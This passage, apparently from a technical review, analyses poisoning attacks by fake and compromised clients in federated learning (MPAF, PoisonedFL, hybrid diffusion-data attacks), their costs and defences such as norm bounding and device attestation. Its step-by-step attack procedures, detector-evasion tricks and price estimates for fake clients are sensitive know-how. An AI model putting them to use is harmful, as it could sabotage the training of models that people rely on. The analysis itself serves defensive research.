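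Their own attack, MPAF, gives the fake clients a fixed target. The attacker chooses a bad model θ′, for instance one with random parameters. Whenever the server selects a fake client, it sends

λ(θ′ − θ)

where θ is the current shared model and λ is a multiplier, one million by default. This update points from the current model towards the bad one.

Suppose that a model has one parameter, which is now 8 and should be 10, and that the attacker's bad model has the value 0. Ten genuine clients each send half the remaining distance to 10, which is +1 in this round. One fake client sends λ(0 − 8). With a server learning rate of 1, the results are:

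| Aggregation rule | λ | Combined update this round | Where the parameter ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1 | +0.18 | Settles at 8.33 |
| Plain average | 1,000,000 | −727,272 | Swings ever further from 0, changing sign each round |
| Norm bounding with a threshold of 1 | 1,000,000 | +0.82 | Settles at 9.8 |

Under plain averaging with a large λ, the model overshoots the attacker's target. The choice of target hardly matters then, because any sufficiently long update ruins the model. With norm bounding, the fake client's update can have size at most 1 per round, and the parameter settles where the genuine clients' combined updates balance the fake client's.

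### Results for MPAF

Cao and Gong simulated 1,000 genuine clients on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and Purchase. By default, every client took part in every round. They repeated each attack 20 times and reported average accuracy. Their 10% of fake clients is relative to the number of genuine clients, so it appears in the table as a malicious share of 9.1%.

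| Dataset | Aggregation rule | Fake clients | Malicious share | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Plain average | 10 | 1.0% | Falls to random guessing |
| Purchase | Trimmed mean | 100 | 9.1% | Falls by 32 points |
| Purchase | Trimmed mean | 250 | 20% | Falls by 49 points |
| Fashion-MNIST | Trimmed mean and norm bounding | 100 | 9.1% | 68% at best, compared with 85% without attack |

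Both simple attacks did as well as MPAF against plain averaging, so we can learn little about MPAF itself from that result. The trimmed mean is a better test. With 100 fake clients, MPAF reduced accuracy on Purchase by 32 points against the trimmed mean, while the simple attacks reduced it by at most 4.

Extreme values can harm a trimmed mean even though it discards them. Cao and Gong gave the server the true number of fake clients, so with 100 of them it discarded the 100 highest and 100 lowest values of each parameter. If all the fake values are at the low end, the server removes them but also removes the 100 highest genuine values, then averages the 900 lowest genuine ones.

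If the genuine values follow a normal distribution, this shifts the average by about 0.2 of their standard deviation. With 250 fake clients, the shift is about 0.42. If only 0.01% of clients were malicious, the shift would be about 0.0004, so we can learn little about the shares in premise 2 from results for trimmed means at 10%.

MPAF remained effective when the server sampled anywhere from 1% to 100% of clients in each round, since at this share of fake clients even most small samples include one.

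In the norm-bounding test, lowering the threshold weakened the attack, but thresholds below about 100 greatly reduced accuracy even without an attack, because they shortened genuine updates too. The 68% accuracy was the highest Cao and Gong could reach under attack by varying the threshold.

That test combined norm bounding with a trimmed mean, whereas the argument of Shejwalkar and colleagues relies on norm bounding with an ordinary average. Cao and Gong omitted detailed results for the latter because, they said, accuracy was always close to random guessing. In later tests of the same attack, described below, accuracy fell much less on the same dataset, even with twice the ratio of fake to genuine clients. The two sets of experiments used different methods to choose thresholds, which may explain the disagreement.

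### Pushing in one fixed direction

Cao and Gong expected a fixed target to stop the pushes from cancelling out. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (CVPR 2025) found that they still cancel out in MPAF. In a test on MNIST with a trimmed mean, more than 35% of the numbers in a fake client's update changed sign from one round to the next, compared with the half that would change if the signs were random. An attack aimed at a fixed point has to reverse whenever a parameter moves past its target value, as in the second row of the one-parameter example.

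An older attack by compromised clients did more harm when fewer of its signs changed between rounds. For about the first 1,000 rounds, only around 10% changed each round, and the model made many errors. Later the rate rose above 40%, and the model recovered.

The paper's own attack, PoisonedFL, replaces the fixed target with a fixed direction:

1. Before the attack begins, the attacker picks a plus or a minus sign at random for every parameter and keeps these signs throughout training.
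2. In each round, all the selected fake clients send an update with exactly these signs.
3. The attacker sets the length of the update in proportion to the shared model's last change, so that it doesn't stand out. Parameters that genuine clients seem to be changing most receive the largest values.
4. The attacker regularly checks whether the model has moved in the chosen direction over the past 50 rounds. If the signs match no better than chance, the server is probably filtering out the updates, and the attacker makes them shorter.

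The direction is arbitrary, since moving a neural network's parameters far enough in a random direction destroys its accuracy. Runs on photographs with six different random directions gave similar results.

Like XFED, PoisonedFL needs successive versions of the shared model, which a compromised phone working alone in a large population rarely receives. But one attacker controls all the fake clients and can pool the versions they receive. If fake clients make up 10% of the population, nearly every cohort will include at least one.

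The tests had 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones, a malicious share of 16.7%, and the server selected a tenth of all clients in each round. Training lasted 6,000 to 10,000 rounds. With norm bounding and an ordinary average, the final models reached these accuracies:

| Dataset | No attack | MPAF | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.7% | 69.0% | 9.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 84.4% | 56.3% | 13.7% |
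| Purchase | 91.7% | 74.0% | 29.3% |
| CIFAR10 | 65.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| FEMNIST | 73.8% | 12.7% | 4.5% |

PoisonedFL also caused large losses under the seven other defences. The smallest loss was about 16 points, on Purchase with FLAME, which groups updates by direction and drops suspicious groups. MPAF had almost no effect under several of these defences. Multi-Krum, for example, can easily reject an update that is a million times too long.

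The defences failed for different reasons. On Purchase, Multi-Krum accepted about 32% of the malicious updates and FLAME about 44%. FLTrust, the only consistently effective defence against XFED, gave malicious updates slightly higher trust scores on average than genuine ones. FLDetector, which flags clients that behave inconsistently over time, classified every fake client as genuine because their behaviour was perfectly consistent.

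Norm bounding limited the harm in each round, but the harm accumulated. Over 6,000 rounds, malicious clients that always push in the same direction can contribute a total of up to 1,000 times the norm threshold if they make up 16.7% of clients, compared with 0.6 times if they make up 0.01%.

The experiment set the threshold in each round to the average length of the genuine updates, which may have helped the attacker. As the attack moves the model away from a good solution, genuine clients may send longer updates to correct it, which would raise the threshold and let the fake clients move the model further. A fixed threshold wouldn't have this weakness, though a badly chosen one could still let the attack through.

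PoisonedFL also worked with fewer fake clients. On CIFAR10, it defeated every defence except Multi-Krum and FLAME when there were 5% as many fake clients as genuine ones (4.8% of all clients). The smallest number tested was 1% of the genuine clients, which is still about a hundred times the ceiling for model poisoning.

An operator who tested the model before release would notice damage on this scale, so the threat from MPAF and PoisonedFL is mainly that training fails, not that a subtly worse model is deployed. Restoring an earlier model and resuming training wouldn't stop the attack, because fake clients take part in almost every round.

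### Defences since PoisonedFL

The PoisonedFL experiments included defences designed to stop the attack. One flagged the clients whose updates changed signs least often. It caught the fake clients until the attacker randomly reversed about 8% of the signs in their updates, after which the detector failed and the model still collapsed. Another looked for groups of clients with nearly identical updates, and the attacker evaded it by adding different noise to each fake client's update.

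These detectors need access to individual updates. The sign check also requires tracking the same client over several rounds, which is impossible if phones take part anonymously and rarely.

FoolsGold, which is designed to detect groups of clients with a common purpose, wasn't among the eight main defences. It would probably catch the basic version of PoisonedFL, in which all fake clients in a round send the same update. It is less clear whether it would catch the version with added noise. At the noise level that defeated the other similarity check, two fake updates would still have a cosine similarity of about 0.4, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. FoolsGold might detect them if genuine updates are much less similar to each other.

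Researchers continue to publish defences, but they often test them against older attacks. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) tested its defence against four established attacks and two combinations of them, but not PoisonedFL. By default, all clients took part in every round. *FLAegis* (2025) used five attacks, ranging from label flipping to ones that adapt to the defence. The attacks in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) include label flipping and a method that adds small changes to the average update. Good results against such attacks don't show that a defence would stop one that pushes the model in the same direction for thousands of rounds.

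*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes the more realistic assumption that the number of active attackers varies from round to round and that attackers may sometimes be a majority. The server reduces each update to two numbers, groups similar updates and identifies the genuine group using a few clients known to be honest, of which it needs at least two.

This could help against fake clients, because adding more of them doesn't change which clients the server trusts. But the server needs a way to know that the trusted clients are honest. An operator who can verify a few phones may be able to verify many more, and could then use the same check to keep fake clients out.

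### What the attacks imply for premise 1

These experiments give good reason to expect common defences to fail when fake clients make up 5% to 20% of the population. They don't test whether fake clients can reach that share, because every simulation begins with the fake clients already admitted.

Researchers who study Sybils (fake clients) in federated learning have openly assumed that verification won't stop the attacker. In 2018, Fung and colleagues assumed that an attacker could get past any account verification. Their 2020 paper names CAPTCHAs and device-specific cryptographic keys as ways to prevent Sybils, then assumes that the system has no such checks or that the attacker can bypass them. The PoisonedFL paper likewise assumes that cross-device systems are open to any client, including fake ones. It excludes most cross-silo training because banks and hospitals usually go through verification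 before they join, which implies that verification can make the attack much harder.

Cao and Gong's evidence shows that an attacker can cheaply run many copies of Android in emulators, but it doesn't fill this gap because a server may refuse updates from emulators. The server could, for example, check for root access, which Cao and Gong count as an advantage for the attacker. Mouri and colleagues similarly say that emulators are a relatively cheap way to add clients but raise the risk of detection.

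Premise 1 is an assumption. If it holds, an attacker is limited to the small shares at which norm bounding worked well in the simulations. Otherwise, an operator can't rely on norm bounding, even if compromised phones are as rare as premise 2 claims.

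## Attackers who combine compromised and fake clients

The fake clients in the experiments with MPAF and PoisonedFL had no genuine data to imitate. Mozaffari and colleagues asked how much more harm fake clients could do if the attacker also compromised a few real ones and used their data. They placed attackers on a scale from cheap ones with only fake clients to expensive ones with only compromised clients, with a "hybrid" attacker in between. According to their figures, the hybrid attacker does nearly as much damage as one with only compromised clients, at about the cost of one with only fake clients.

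They expect such attacks mainly where the clients are cameras, routers and similar devices, which often belong to botnets already.

### How the mixed attack works

1. The attacker takes over a few genuine clients and copies their data.
2. For each class of image, the attacker trains a diffusion model, a type of generator that learns to turn random noise into pictures like its examples.
3. The attacker generates five images per class for every fake client and divides them unevenly, as real data would be.
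4. In each round, the attacker works out what 25 randomly chosen fake clients would send if they trained honestly on these images, and averages the results.
5. The attacker adds a harmful change to this average and makes it as large as the server's aggregation rule will let through.
6. Every malicious client that the server selects sends the resulting update.

The data matter because the attacker must estimate the normal spread of honest updates to hide malicious updates within it. This kind of attack also requires knowing the aggregation rule, which MPAF does not require.

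### Results at a 10% malicious share

Mozaffari and colleagues divided CIFAR10 among 1,000 clients and selected 25 of them in each of 2,000 rounds. They used MPAF to represent an attacker who has only fake clients. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, when 10% of all clients were malicious.

| Aggregation rule | Accuracy without attack | 112 fake | 1 compromised, 110 fake | 5 compromised, 106 fake | 100 compromised |
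|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 83.4% | 1.3 | 35.2 | 47.8 | 49.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 83.7% | 39.8 | 54.2 | 55.8 | 55.8 |
| Median | 76.1% | 27.0 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.0 |
| Norm bounding, threshold 0.5 | 78.9% | 26.3 | 29.4 | 34.1 | 37.1 |
| Norm bounding, threshold 2 | 83.7% | 58.0 | 73.7 | 73.7 | 73.7 |
| Estimated cost of the attack | | $112 | $111 | $500 | $10,000 |

Genuine data helped attackers most against Multi-Krum, which easily rejects MPAF's enormous updates. Replacing one fake client with a compromised one raised the loss from 1.3 to 35.2 points at no extra cost.

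Norm bounding, the defence that the 2022 argument relies on, failed even against fake clients without data. With the looser threshold, every attack that used genuine data kept the model's accuracy at the level of random guessing. The tighter threshold helped but lowered accuracy by about 5 points when nobody was attacking.

Mozaffari and colleagues attribute this to the length of the updates. As the model converges, honest updates become shorter than the threshold, while malicious ones stay at the maximum length it allows. In their example, malicious updates had the greater effect after about round 1,500. That can't be the whole explanation, because the accuracy they report is the highest from any round, including the first 1,500. For the same reason, an operator couldn't avoid these losses by reverting to an earlier version of the model.

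At 5%, the smallest malicious share they tested, fake clients alone caused a loss of 7.8 points with the tighter threshold and 44.1 with the looser one. Shejwalkar and colleagues had found losses below 1 point at a share of 1%, so norm bounding seems to become inadequate somewhere between 1% and 5%, at least on this dataset.

Accuracy losses were much smaller on FEMNIST, with 3,400 clients, than on CIFAR10. With median aggregation and a 10% share of malicious clients, accuracy fell by 2.5 points when all of them were fake, 4.7 when four were compromised and the rest fake, and 6.0 when all were compromised. With norm bounding at the tighter threshold, the corresponding losses were 2.5, 2.8 and 4.9 points. Mozaffari and colleagues don't explain the difference between the datasets, but it is a reason not to apply the CIFAR10 losses to a phone keyboard.

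### How much the genuine data contribute

Mozaffari and colleagues also tried giving the fake clients plain copies of the data from five compromised clients. Under Multi-Krum, the model lost only 6.5 points, compared with 47.8 when the data came from the diffusion model and 43.5 when it came from an older type of image generator. They attribute the copied data's weak effect to the malicious clients' updates being too similar, which leaves the attacker less room to search for a harmful update.

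The generated images apparently don't have to be good, and their variety seems to matter more than their realism. In the least demanding mixed attack, the single compromised client had one picture of an aeroplane and no pictures for three of the ten classes. The diffusion model could do little more than reproduce the aeroplane with some noise added, yet the attack still caused a 35.2-point drop under Multi-Krum.

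Their other results for copied data make the comparison with MPAF harder to interpret. Under the trimmed mean, copied data caused a loss of 9.6 points, far less than the 39.8 that MPAF caused with no data. The same happened under the median and norm bounding. The mixed attack and MPAF use different methods as well as different data, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much genuine data help an attacker. PoisonedFL, which also uses no data, got many of its updates past Multi-Krum. An attacker with a better method might therefore gain little from compromising genuine clients.

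An attacker who wants genuine data may not have to break into a device. Mozaffari and colleagues note that public data can be used instead if they resemble what clients hold, though such data often don't exist for proprietary applications. Anyone can also install a public app and use it normally, which produces one genuine client's data.

### The price model

The dollar figures rest on two assumptions, for which Mozaffari and colleagues give no source: a zombie device costs $1, and 1% of zombies already run the target app. To get m compromised clients, the attacker has to buy 100m zombies and discard the 99% without the app. Fake clients need no existing app, because the attacker can install it. The costs in dollars are

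- m fake clients: m
- m compromised clients: 100m
- m malicious clients, of which m′ are compromised: the larger of 100m′ and m

If an attacker buys 111 zombies to host fake clients, on average about one of them will already run the app, so a single compromised client adds no cost. But there is a 33% chance that none of the 111 has the app, and an attacker who wants to be 95% sure of finding one needs about 300.

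Compromised clients cost 100 times as much as fake ones only because one zombie in 100 runs the app, so the price of a zombie does not affect this ratio. If one in ten ran it, the attack with 100 compromised clients would cost $1,000 instead of $10,000.

The two assumptions are also connected. Botnet devices are cheap partly because they are TV boxes and cameras, which run few of the apps an attacker would want to target. Phones that run those apps probably cost more. The model also leaves out the cost of engineers, the cost of training the image generator, and any check the server makes before admitting a client.

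### What the same attack costs in a larger population

The $112 attack applies to a population of 1,000. If there are G honest clients and the attacker wants a share f of the enlarged population, the number of fake clients needed is

a = f · G / (1 − f)

At $1 each, the number of fake clients is also the cost in dollars.

| Honest clients | Fake clients for 1% | Fake clients for 10% |
|---|---|---|
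| 1,000 | 10 | 111 |
| 800,000 | 8,100 | 89,000 |
| 16.6 million | 168,000 | 1.8 million |
| 1 billion | 10.1 million | 111 million |

The middle rows are the smallest and largest Gboard populations that Xu and colleagues estimated. A 10% share of one of these would cost between $89,000 and $1.8 million, which many criminal groups could afford. For a billion clients, the same share would cost $111 million, compared with $2.8 billion for phones at $25 each. Fake clients make a given share cheaper, but the cost still grows in proportion to the population.

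A mixed attack probably doesn't need more compromised clients as the population grows, because its image generator needs the same number of examples regardless. A few compromised clients might therefore be enough even among a billion. Mozaffari and colleagues never varied the population size, so they didn't test this.

An attacker who uses only compromised clients would run out of devices to compromise long before running out of money. If 1% of zombie devices run the app, the attacker would need ten billion of them to compromise 10% of a billion clients.

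Keeping fake clients constantly available could cut the attacker's cost a hundredfold. If honest phones were available only 1% of the time and the server couldn't limit how often a device returns, an attacker could fill 10% of each cohort drawn from a billion phones with 1.1 million fake clients, at a cost of $1.1 million.

### Recent prices for accounts and devices

Cao and Gong argued that emulation makes fake clients cheap. An emulator running on the attacker's own computer may well cost less than $1. No one has published a price for enrolling a fake client in federated training, but other kinds of fraud use similar parts.

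If the app requires an account, a fake client needs one. University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) describes an index of what sellers charge to receive the text message that confirms a new account. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), the study behind the index, covers more than 500 platforms and 197 countries. In the year to July 2025, a verification cost an average of $0.10 in the United Kingdom, $0.26 in the United States and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo ID.

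When the Cambridge researchers bought verifications for American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and over 90% with another. The difference depended largely on whether the provider used physical SIM cards or virtual numbers. If buyers also pay for failed attempts, a working account would cost $1.24 from the worse provider and $0.29 from the better one at the average American price. Accounts with an established reputation cost much more. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* lists a shop that sells trusted Google advertising accounts for £5 to €300.

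The other main part is something that looks like a phone. Group-IB, a security company, describes a market in cloud phones, which are Android devices that customers rent in a data centre and control remotely. They cost as little as $0.10 to $0.50 an hour, and one provider charges $10 to $30 a month per device.

Real hardware costs more. *FunFoneFarm and the Off-the-Shelf Scam Economy*, by Elizen, Santos and Sell, describes how they bought and took apart a phone farm, a rack of phone circuit boards that one person can operate together. The boards often come from broken or rejected phones. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported from this research that a rack of 20 boards cost $1,000, or $50 per board, and that renting 25 virtual phones cost $1,200 a month, or $48 per phone. Home internet addresses, which hide that the devices are in one place, added about $3 per device each month.

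The next table applies these prices to the 111 million fake clients that make up 10% of a population with a billion honest ones.

| Purchase | Price per client | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Text-message verification, United Kingdom | $0.10 | $11 million |
| Text-message verification, United States | $0.26 | $29 million |
| Zombie device, assumed price | $1 | $111 million |
| Text-message verification, Japan | $4.93 | $548 million |
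| Cloud phone for one month | $10–30 | $1.1–3.3 billion |
| Circuit board in a phone farm | $50 | $5.6 billion |

Verification is only part of what a fake client needs, and a system with anonymous participation, such as Google's, doesn't require it. For such a system, the device cost matters most, and most published device prices are well above $1.

But an attacker may not need a separate device for every client. Elizen and colleagues found that the user of a cloud phone can change its model and other identifiers, so one rented phone could pose as many clients in turn. If each appearance took ten minutes, a phone rented at $0.10 an hour could pose as six clients an hour, at less than 2 cents each. All 111 million fake clients could then appear once for about $1.9 million. The attacker would have to pay again for each further appearance, and a server that recognises the underlying hardware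 would count all the clients from one phone as a single device.

Detection also affects the cost of emulated clients. Group-IB estimates that major platforms came to recognise about 95% of common emulators. If each emulated client cost 5 cents to run and had an independent 5% chance of getting in, the attacker would spend an average of $1 for each one that succeeded. But copies of one emulator resemble each other, so a check that catches one will probably catch most of them. The cost therefore depends mainly on whether the attacker can defeat the check at all.

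Large orders might also exhaust the market. Cambridge found that sellers stock millions of verifications for countries such as the United States, far fewer than 111 million. Extra demand also seems to push prices up. In the month before national elections, the price of a verification rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp.

The supply is much greater over a longer period. In October 2025, police in several European countries shut down a service that used racks of SIM cards to confirm accounts. They seized 1,200 devices and 40,000 SIM cards, according to Eurojust, the EU agency for judicial cooperation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Criminal SIM Card Supply Network Busted by Europol* reports that investigators estimated the service had enabled 49 million fake accounts. If all of these had been clients alongside a billion genuine ones, 4.7% of clients would have been malicious.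 But the accounts were spread across many platforms, and fake accounts often don't last. PPC Land cites an estimate that Facebook alone banned about 3.5 billion in 2025.

### The two roles of zombie devices

Shejwalkar and colleagues treat zombie devices as an expensive way to compromise clients, while Mozaffari and colleagues also treat them as cheap hosts for fake clients.

If a botnet has ten million compromised devices and 1% of them run an app with a billion users, those devices make up 0.01% of the app's clients, which is the ceiling for model poisoning. If the attacker also installs the app on the rest of the botnet, the share rises to about 1%, which only premise 1 rules out.

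In January 2026, the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that the operators of a botnet called Kimwolf earned money partly by installing apps on infected devices. The botnet had infected more than two million devices, about two-thirds of them Android TV boxes. If the server accepted two million fake clients, they would be enough to make up 10% of the largest Gboard population that Xu and colleagues report. Removing the infection might not help for long, since Kimwolf once grew back from almost nothing to two million devices within days of a takedown.

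Criminals also disguise infected devices as phones. In July, KrebsOnSecurity (2026) described how Pedro Falé of the security company Bitsight registered an expired web address that a brand of TV box still contacted. About 38,000 boxes connected to it, and nearly all identified themselves as phones made by Samsung, Xiaomi and other companies. The boxes' operators used them to click on advertisements on websites the operators had set up. This was ad fraud, and nobody has reported the same trick in federated learning.

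Bitsight estimated that the fraud brought in nearly $50,000 a day, or about $1.30 per box. That is roughly 250 times the estimated income per device for GreedyRat, which mainly sells bandwidth. If a box can earn $1.30 a day, its operators have no reason to sell it outright for $1, although they might rent out spare capacity for less. The boxes commit ad fraud only while the television is off, because the fraud takes a lot of processing power. Honest training would compete for the same hours, but an attacker who fabricates updates, as in MPAF, needs almost no processing power.

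## Whether deployments can keep fake clients out

The TV boxes that passed for Samsung phones only had to report a model name. A federated learning server can require cryptographic proof instead, and most of the remaining disagreement is about whether operators require it and how well it keeps fake clients out.

The experiments on the two sides hardly conflict. With norm bounding, losses stayed below about 1 point in Shejwalkar and colleagues' simulations with 1% of clients malicious, but were much larger in simulations with 5% or more. The two sides differ because Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems keep Sybils out, while Cao and Gong assume that emulated phones get in. Neither paper tests its assumption on a real deployment.

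Mozaffari and colleagues accept the first assumption for Gboard and Siri but not for applications built on third-party software. They add that a model trained on the users of a social network such as Facebook or Twitter would have fake clients from the start, because many accounts are already fake. They write that earlier work has thoroughly discussed the protection for Gboard and Siri, but the 2022 paper gives it only a few sentences and presents it as an assumption. The evidence therefore has to come from operators' documentation and from what attestation can prove.

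### How attestation works

Remote attestation lets one machine check what software another is running. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual protocol, in which a device measures its own software, signs the measurement with a key that its hardware protects, and sends the result to whoever wants to check it.

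Apple's *Secure your apps with App Attest* (2026) explains how an app developer can do this on Apple devices:

1. The app asks the device to create a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key stays in the Secure Enclave, a protected part of the hardware.
2. The developer's server sends the app a challenge, a value that the answer must include, so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
3. The device sends data about its hardware to Apple. Apple checks them and returns a signed statement that the key belongs to genuine Apple hardware and to a particular app.
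4. The app passes the statement to the developer's server, which verifies the signatures, the challenge and the app's identity. The server has to do this itself, because an app that someone has tampered with could simply approve itself.
5. The app signs later messages with the same key. Each signature contains a counter that must keep rising, which exposes copied messages.

Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server* suggests signing messages at critical moments, such as a request for premium content. In federated learning, the obvious time to do this is when a phone sends its update.

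Android works similarly. According to Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation*, a phone's answer comes with a chain of certificates that leads back to a Google root key. The server verifies each signature and checks whether Google has revoked any of the certificates. Phones that launch with Android 16 receive their certificates online rather than in the factory, which lets Google revoke a single device's key.

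Developers who don't want to build this themselves can use Play Integrity, a service that returns a verdict on each request. By default, Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API* explains, it covers whether the device is genuine, whether the app is unmodified, and whether the user got it from Google Play. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* describes three grades of device verdict, which Google tightened in May 2025:

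| Verdict | What it requires on Android 13 or later |
|---|---|
| Basic | A physical Android device, which may be rooted |
| Device | A genuine certified device with a locked bootloader and the manufacturer's certified system |
| Strong | The same, plus security updates from the past year |

(The bootloader starts the operating system. Locking it stops people from loading an altered one.)

A basic verdict is not enough to keep attackers out, since Google gives no assurance about the security of a device that earns nothing better. When Google added the rule about recent updates, the number of strong verdicts fell by about 14.5%. An operator who requires a strong verdict therefore excludes some honest users, presumably those with older or cheaper phones, but not an attacker who buys new phones. If attackers made up 10% of clients before such a rule and all their phones passed, they would make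 up about 11.5% afterwards.

Developers decide what to do with the service's verdicts, because the service itself doesn't block anyone. Google notes that some developers only collect the verdicts for later analysis. A server that accepts every update whatever the verdict is as open to fake clients as one that collects no verdicts.

The default allowance is also small, at 10,000 requests a day. Bonawitz and colleagues describe an early Gboard model that was trained on data from 1.5 million users in five days, or about 300,000 a day. Checking each user once would have taken 30 times the default allowance. Developers who publish on Google Play can ask for more, but a small developer might not think to ask.

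Attackers do sometimes defeat attestation, so a good verdict is strong evidence that a client is genuine rather than proof.

### What operators have published

The most direct statement about a production system is still Bonawitz and colleagues' 2019 description of Google's. They wanted phones to take part anonymously, so they could not check users' identities. Instead, they used Android's attestation to help ensure that only genuine devices and apps took part, and said that it also gave some protection against compromised devices. They said they had not dealt with "content farms using uncompromised phones to steer a model".

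This supports premise 1 for emulators. But the description is seven years old and has no figures on how many devices the check rejected or how strict it was. Operators may have good reason to withhold such details, because they would help attackers as well as researchers.

Later publications are mostly about privacy. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reviews a decade of progress, including production systems at Google, Apple and Meta. Its abstract lists two main obstacles: proving to outsiders that the server protects privacy, and coordinating very different devices. The list does not include malicious clients, perhaps because Google's researchers regard that problem as solved, or just as less pressing.

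In much of this work, attestation checks the server rather than the phones. In *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), the server proves to the phones that it runs only the published code. Google's *On-Device Personalization Federated Compute Server* describes training for Android apps in 13 steps. In one, the aggregator (the program that combines updates) has to prove what it is before it receives the keys to decrypt them. None of the 13 steps checks the phone. The training client is a core part of Android, so a check may exist elsewhere, but a federated system that uses attestation doesn't necessarily keep fake clients out.

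Gboard has since moved to a new design. According to *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026), phones encrypt their data and upload it to trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a server's processor that even the server's operator can't look into. A policy attached to each upload limits which programs may process it, and outsiders can inspect a public log of what the policies allow.

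The new design could change two parts of the dispute. First, if phones upload training examples instead of updates, the server's trusted hardware computes the updates, so clients can no longer carry out model poisoning, only data poisoning. Second, the training schedule no longer depends on which phones are available at the time. This should reduce the advantage of attackers whose phones are always plugged in, if the server limits how much each phone can upload.

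There is less evidence about Siri. Apple's guide is for app developers, so it indicates what Apple can check, but not whether Apple runs those checks when it trains its own models.

### Clients that are hard to classify

A strict check, such as Google's device verdict together with proof that the app is unmodified, gives these results if the attestation itself holds:

| Case | Kind of client | Result | What the attacker can still control |
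|---|---|---|---|
| Emulated phone | Fake | Fails | Nothing |
| Infected TV box on which the attacker installed the app | Fake | Fails | Nothing |
| Infected certified phone on which the attacker installed the app | Fake | May pass | Training data |
| Farm of unmodified phones | Fake | Passes | Training data |
| Real user whom the attacker pays | Compromised | Passes | Training data |
| Users' phones running an app that an insider altered | Compromised | Passes | Data and updates |

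Emulators are the easiest fake clients to exclude. Google returns a blank verdict for an emulator that fails its checks. It accepts only one virtual environment, its own program for playing Android games on a PC, and gives it a separate label that an operator can refuse. So the cheap fake clients that Cao and Gong considered shouldn't get into a system that enforces the check.

A zombie is harder to judge because whether it passes depends on the hardware. The large botnets described earlier consist mainly of uncertified boxes, which would fail the check. A certified phone with ordinary malware could pass, since its system and the target app may both be intact. An operator can also request the phone's malware status, and the Android Developers Blog (2025) describes a prompt that helps users restore a strong verdict with no known malware issues. The malware check covers only malware that Google's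 scanner recognises.

Bonawitz and colleagues left phone farms aside, and attestation can't stop them because the phones and the app are genuine and only the typing is false. At $50 per phone-farm board, filling 10% of Gboard's smallest training population would cost about $4.4 million, and filling 10% of the largest would cost about $92 million. That is far more than using zombies at $1 each, but a government or a large company could afford it.

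Such a farm can choose only its training data, because phones running the genuine app won't send the crafted updates that MPAF, PoisonedFL and the mixed attack use. Attestation therefore weakens fake clients even when it fails to exclude them, and experiments in which 10% of clients send arbitrary updates overstate the danger from a farm. Data poisoning could still do harm at the farm's 10% share, since Shejwalkar and colleagues found losses below 1 point at a share of only 1%. A keyboard also learns from sequences of words, so the farm would control both the inputs and the answers.

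A paid user is a genuine participant who types what the attacker asks for on a genuine phone. The phone is then a compromised client, although nobody has broken into it. No technical check can detect the payment. The number of people involved limits this attack. Reaching the 0.1% ceiling for data poisoning in Gboard's largest population would mean paying about 16,600 people, any of whom could reveal the scheme.

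Attestation does not stop an insider at the app's maker who alters the app before publication. It confirms only that a phone runs the app its maker published, so every copy passes and every user becomes a compromised client. Other controls have to prevent this. Bonawitz and colleagues report that Google's server accepts a training task only if engineers built it from auditable, peer-reviewed code and it passed tests in simulation. The public log in the new Gboard system should also help outsiders notice a change to the server's programs. Neither control covers everything in the app, but both mean that a lone engineer would need to get past colleagues first.

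The check also affects premise 2. If an attacker roots a genuine user's phone to rewrite its updates, the phone will normally fail the device verdict, so working attestation limits both the number of fake clients and the number of compromised clients that can do model poisoning.

### Limits on each person

An attestation can show that a phone is genuine without revealing which phone it is. Venafi, a security company, quotes Google's explanation that each app on a phone receives a different attestation key and that the keys change regularly. This prevents companies from tracking people across apps, but it also makes it hard for a server to tell whether ten attestations came from ten phones or from the same one.

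Google's 2019 system checked devices but had no obvious way to limit how many clients one person could run. Requiring an account would end anonymous participation and help only a little, since a verified account can cost as little as 10 cents.

Apple lets a developer check roughly how many keys an app has created on one device in the past 30 days, without learning whose device it is. A high count suggests that one phone is being used to imitate many. But honest users also raise the count when they reinstall the app or restore the phone, so Apple advises developers to treat a high count as a reason to investigate, not as grounds for blocking anyone.

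A third option is the timer that Gboard runs on the phone. An attacker who controls the software can ignore it, so it works only if the phone has to run the genuine app. An operator who wants anonymous participation therefore depends on attestation both to admit the phone and to stop it from returning too soon.

### Bounding updates that the server can't see

Secure aggregation creates a similar dependence. Gboard's phones shorten their own updates, which works only as long as each phone runs the genuine app.

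Premise 3 relies on norm bounding, which in this arrangement relies on attestation. If attestation fails, attackers can join and can also send updates of any length, so the two defences fail together. The relevant experiments are then those with plain averaging, where a single malicious update can ruin the model.

Cryptographic proofs that a hidden update's norm is within a set limit would let a deployment enforce that limit without having to keep fake clients out. Trusted hardware on the server can do the same. In Google's design for Android apps, the aggregator decrypts and clips the contributions inside a trusted execution environment, so the operator never sees them and the limit holds whatever software the phone runs.

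An operator using ordinary secure aggregation could still set a limit on the total from each group of clients. Bonawitz and colleagues explain that the work the protocol requires grows with the square of the number of phones, which in practice limited it to hundreds at a time. Google's server therefore splits a large cohort into groups, adds up each group securely, and then combines the group totals, which it can see.

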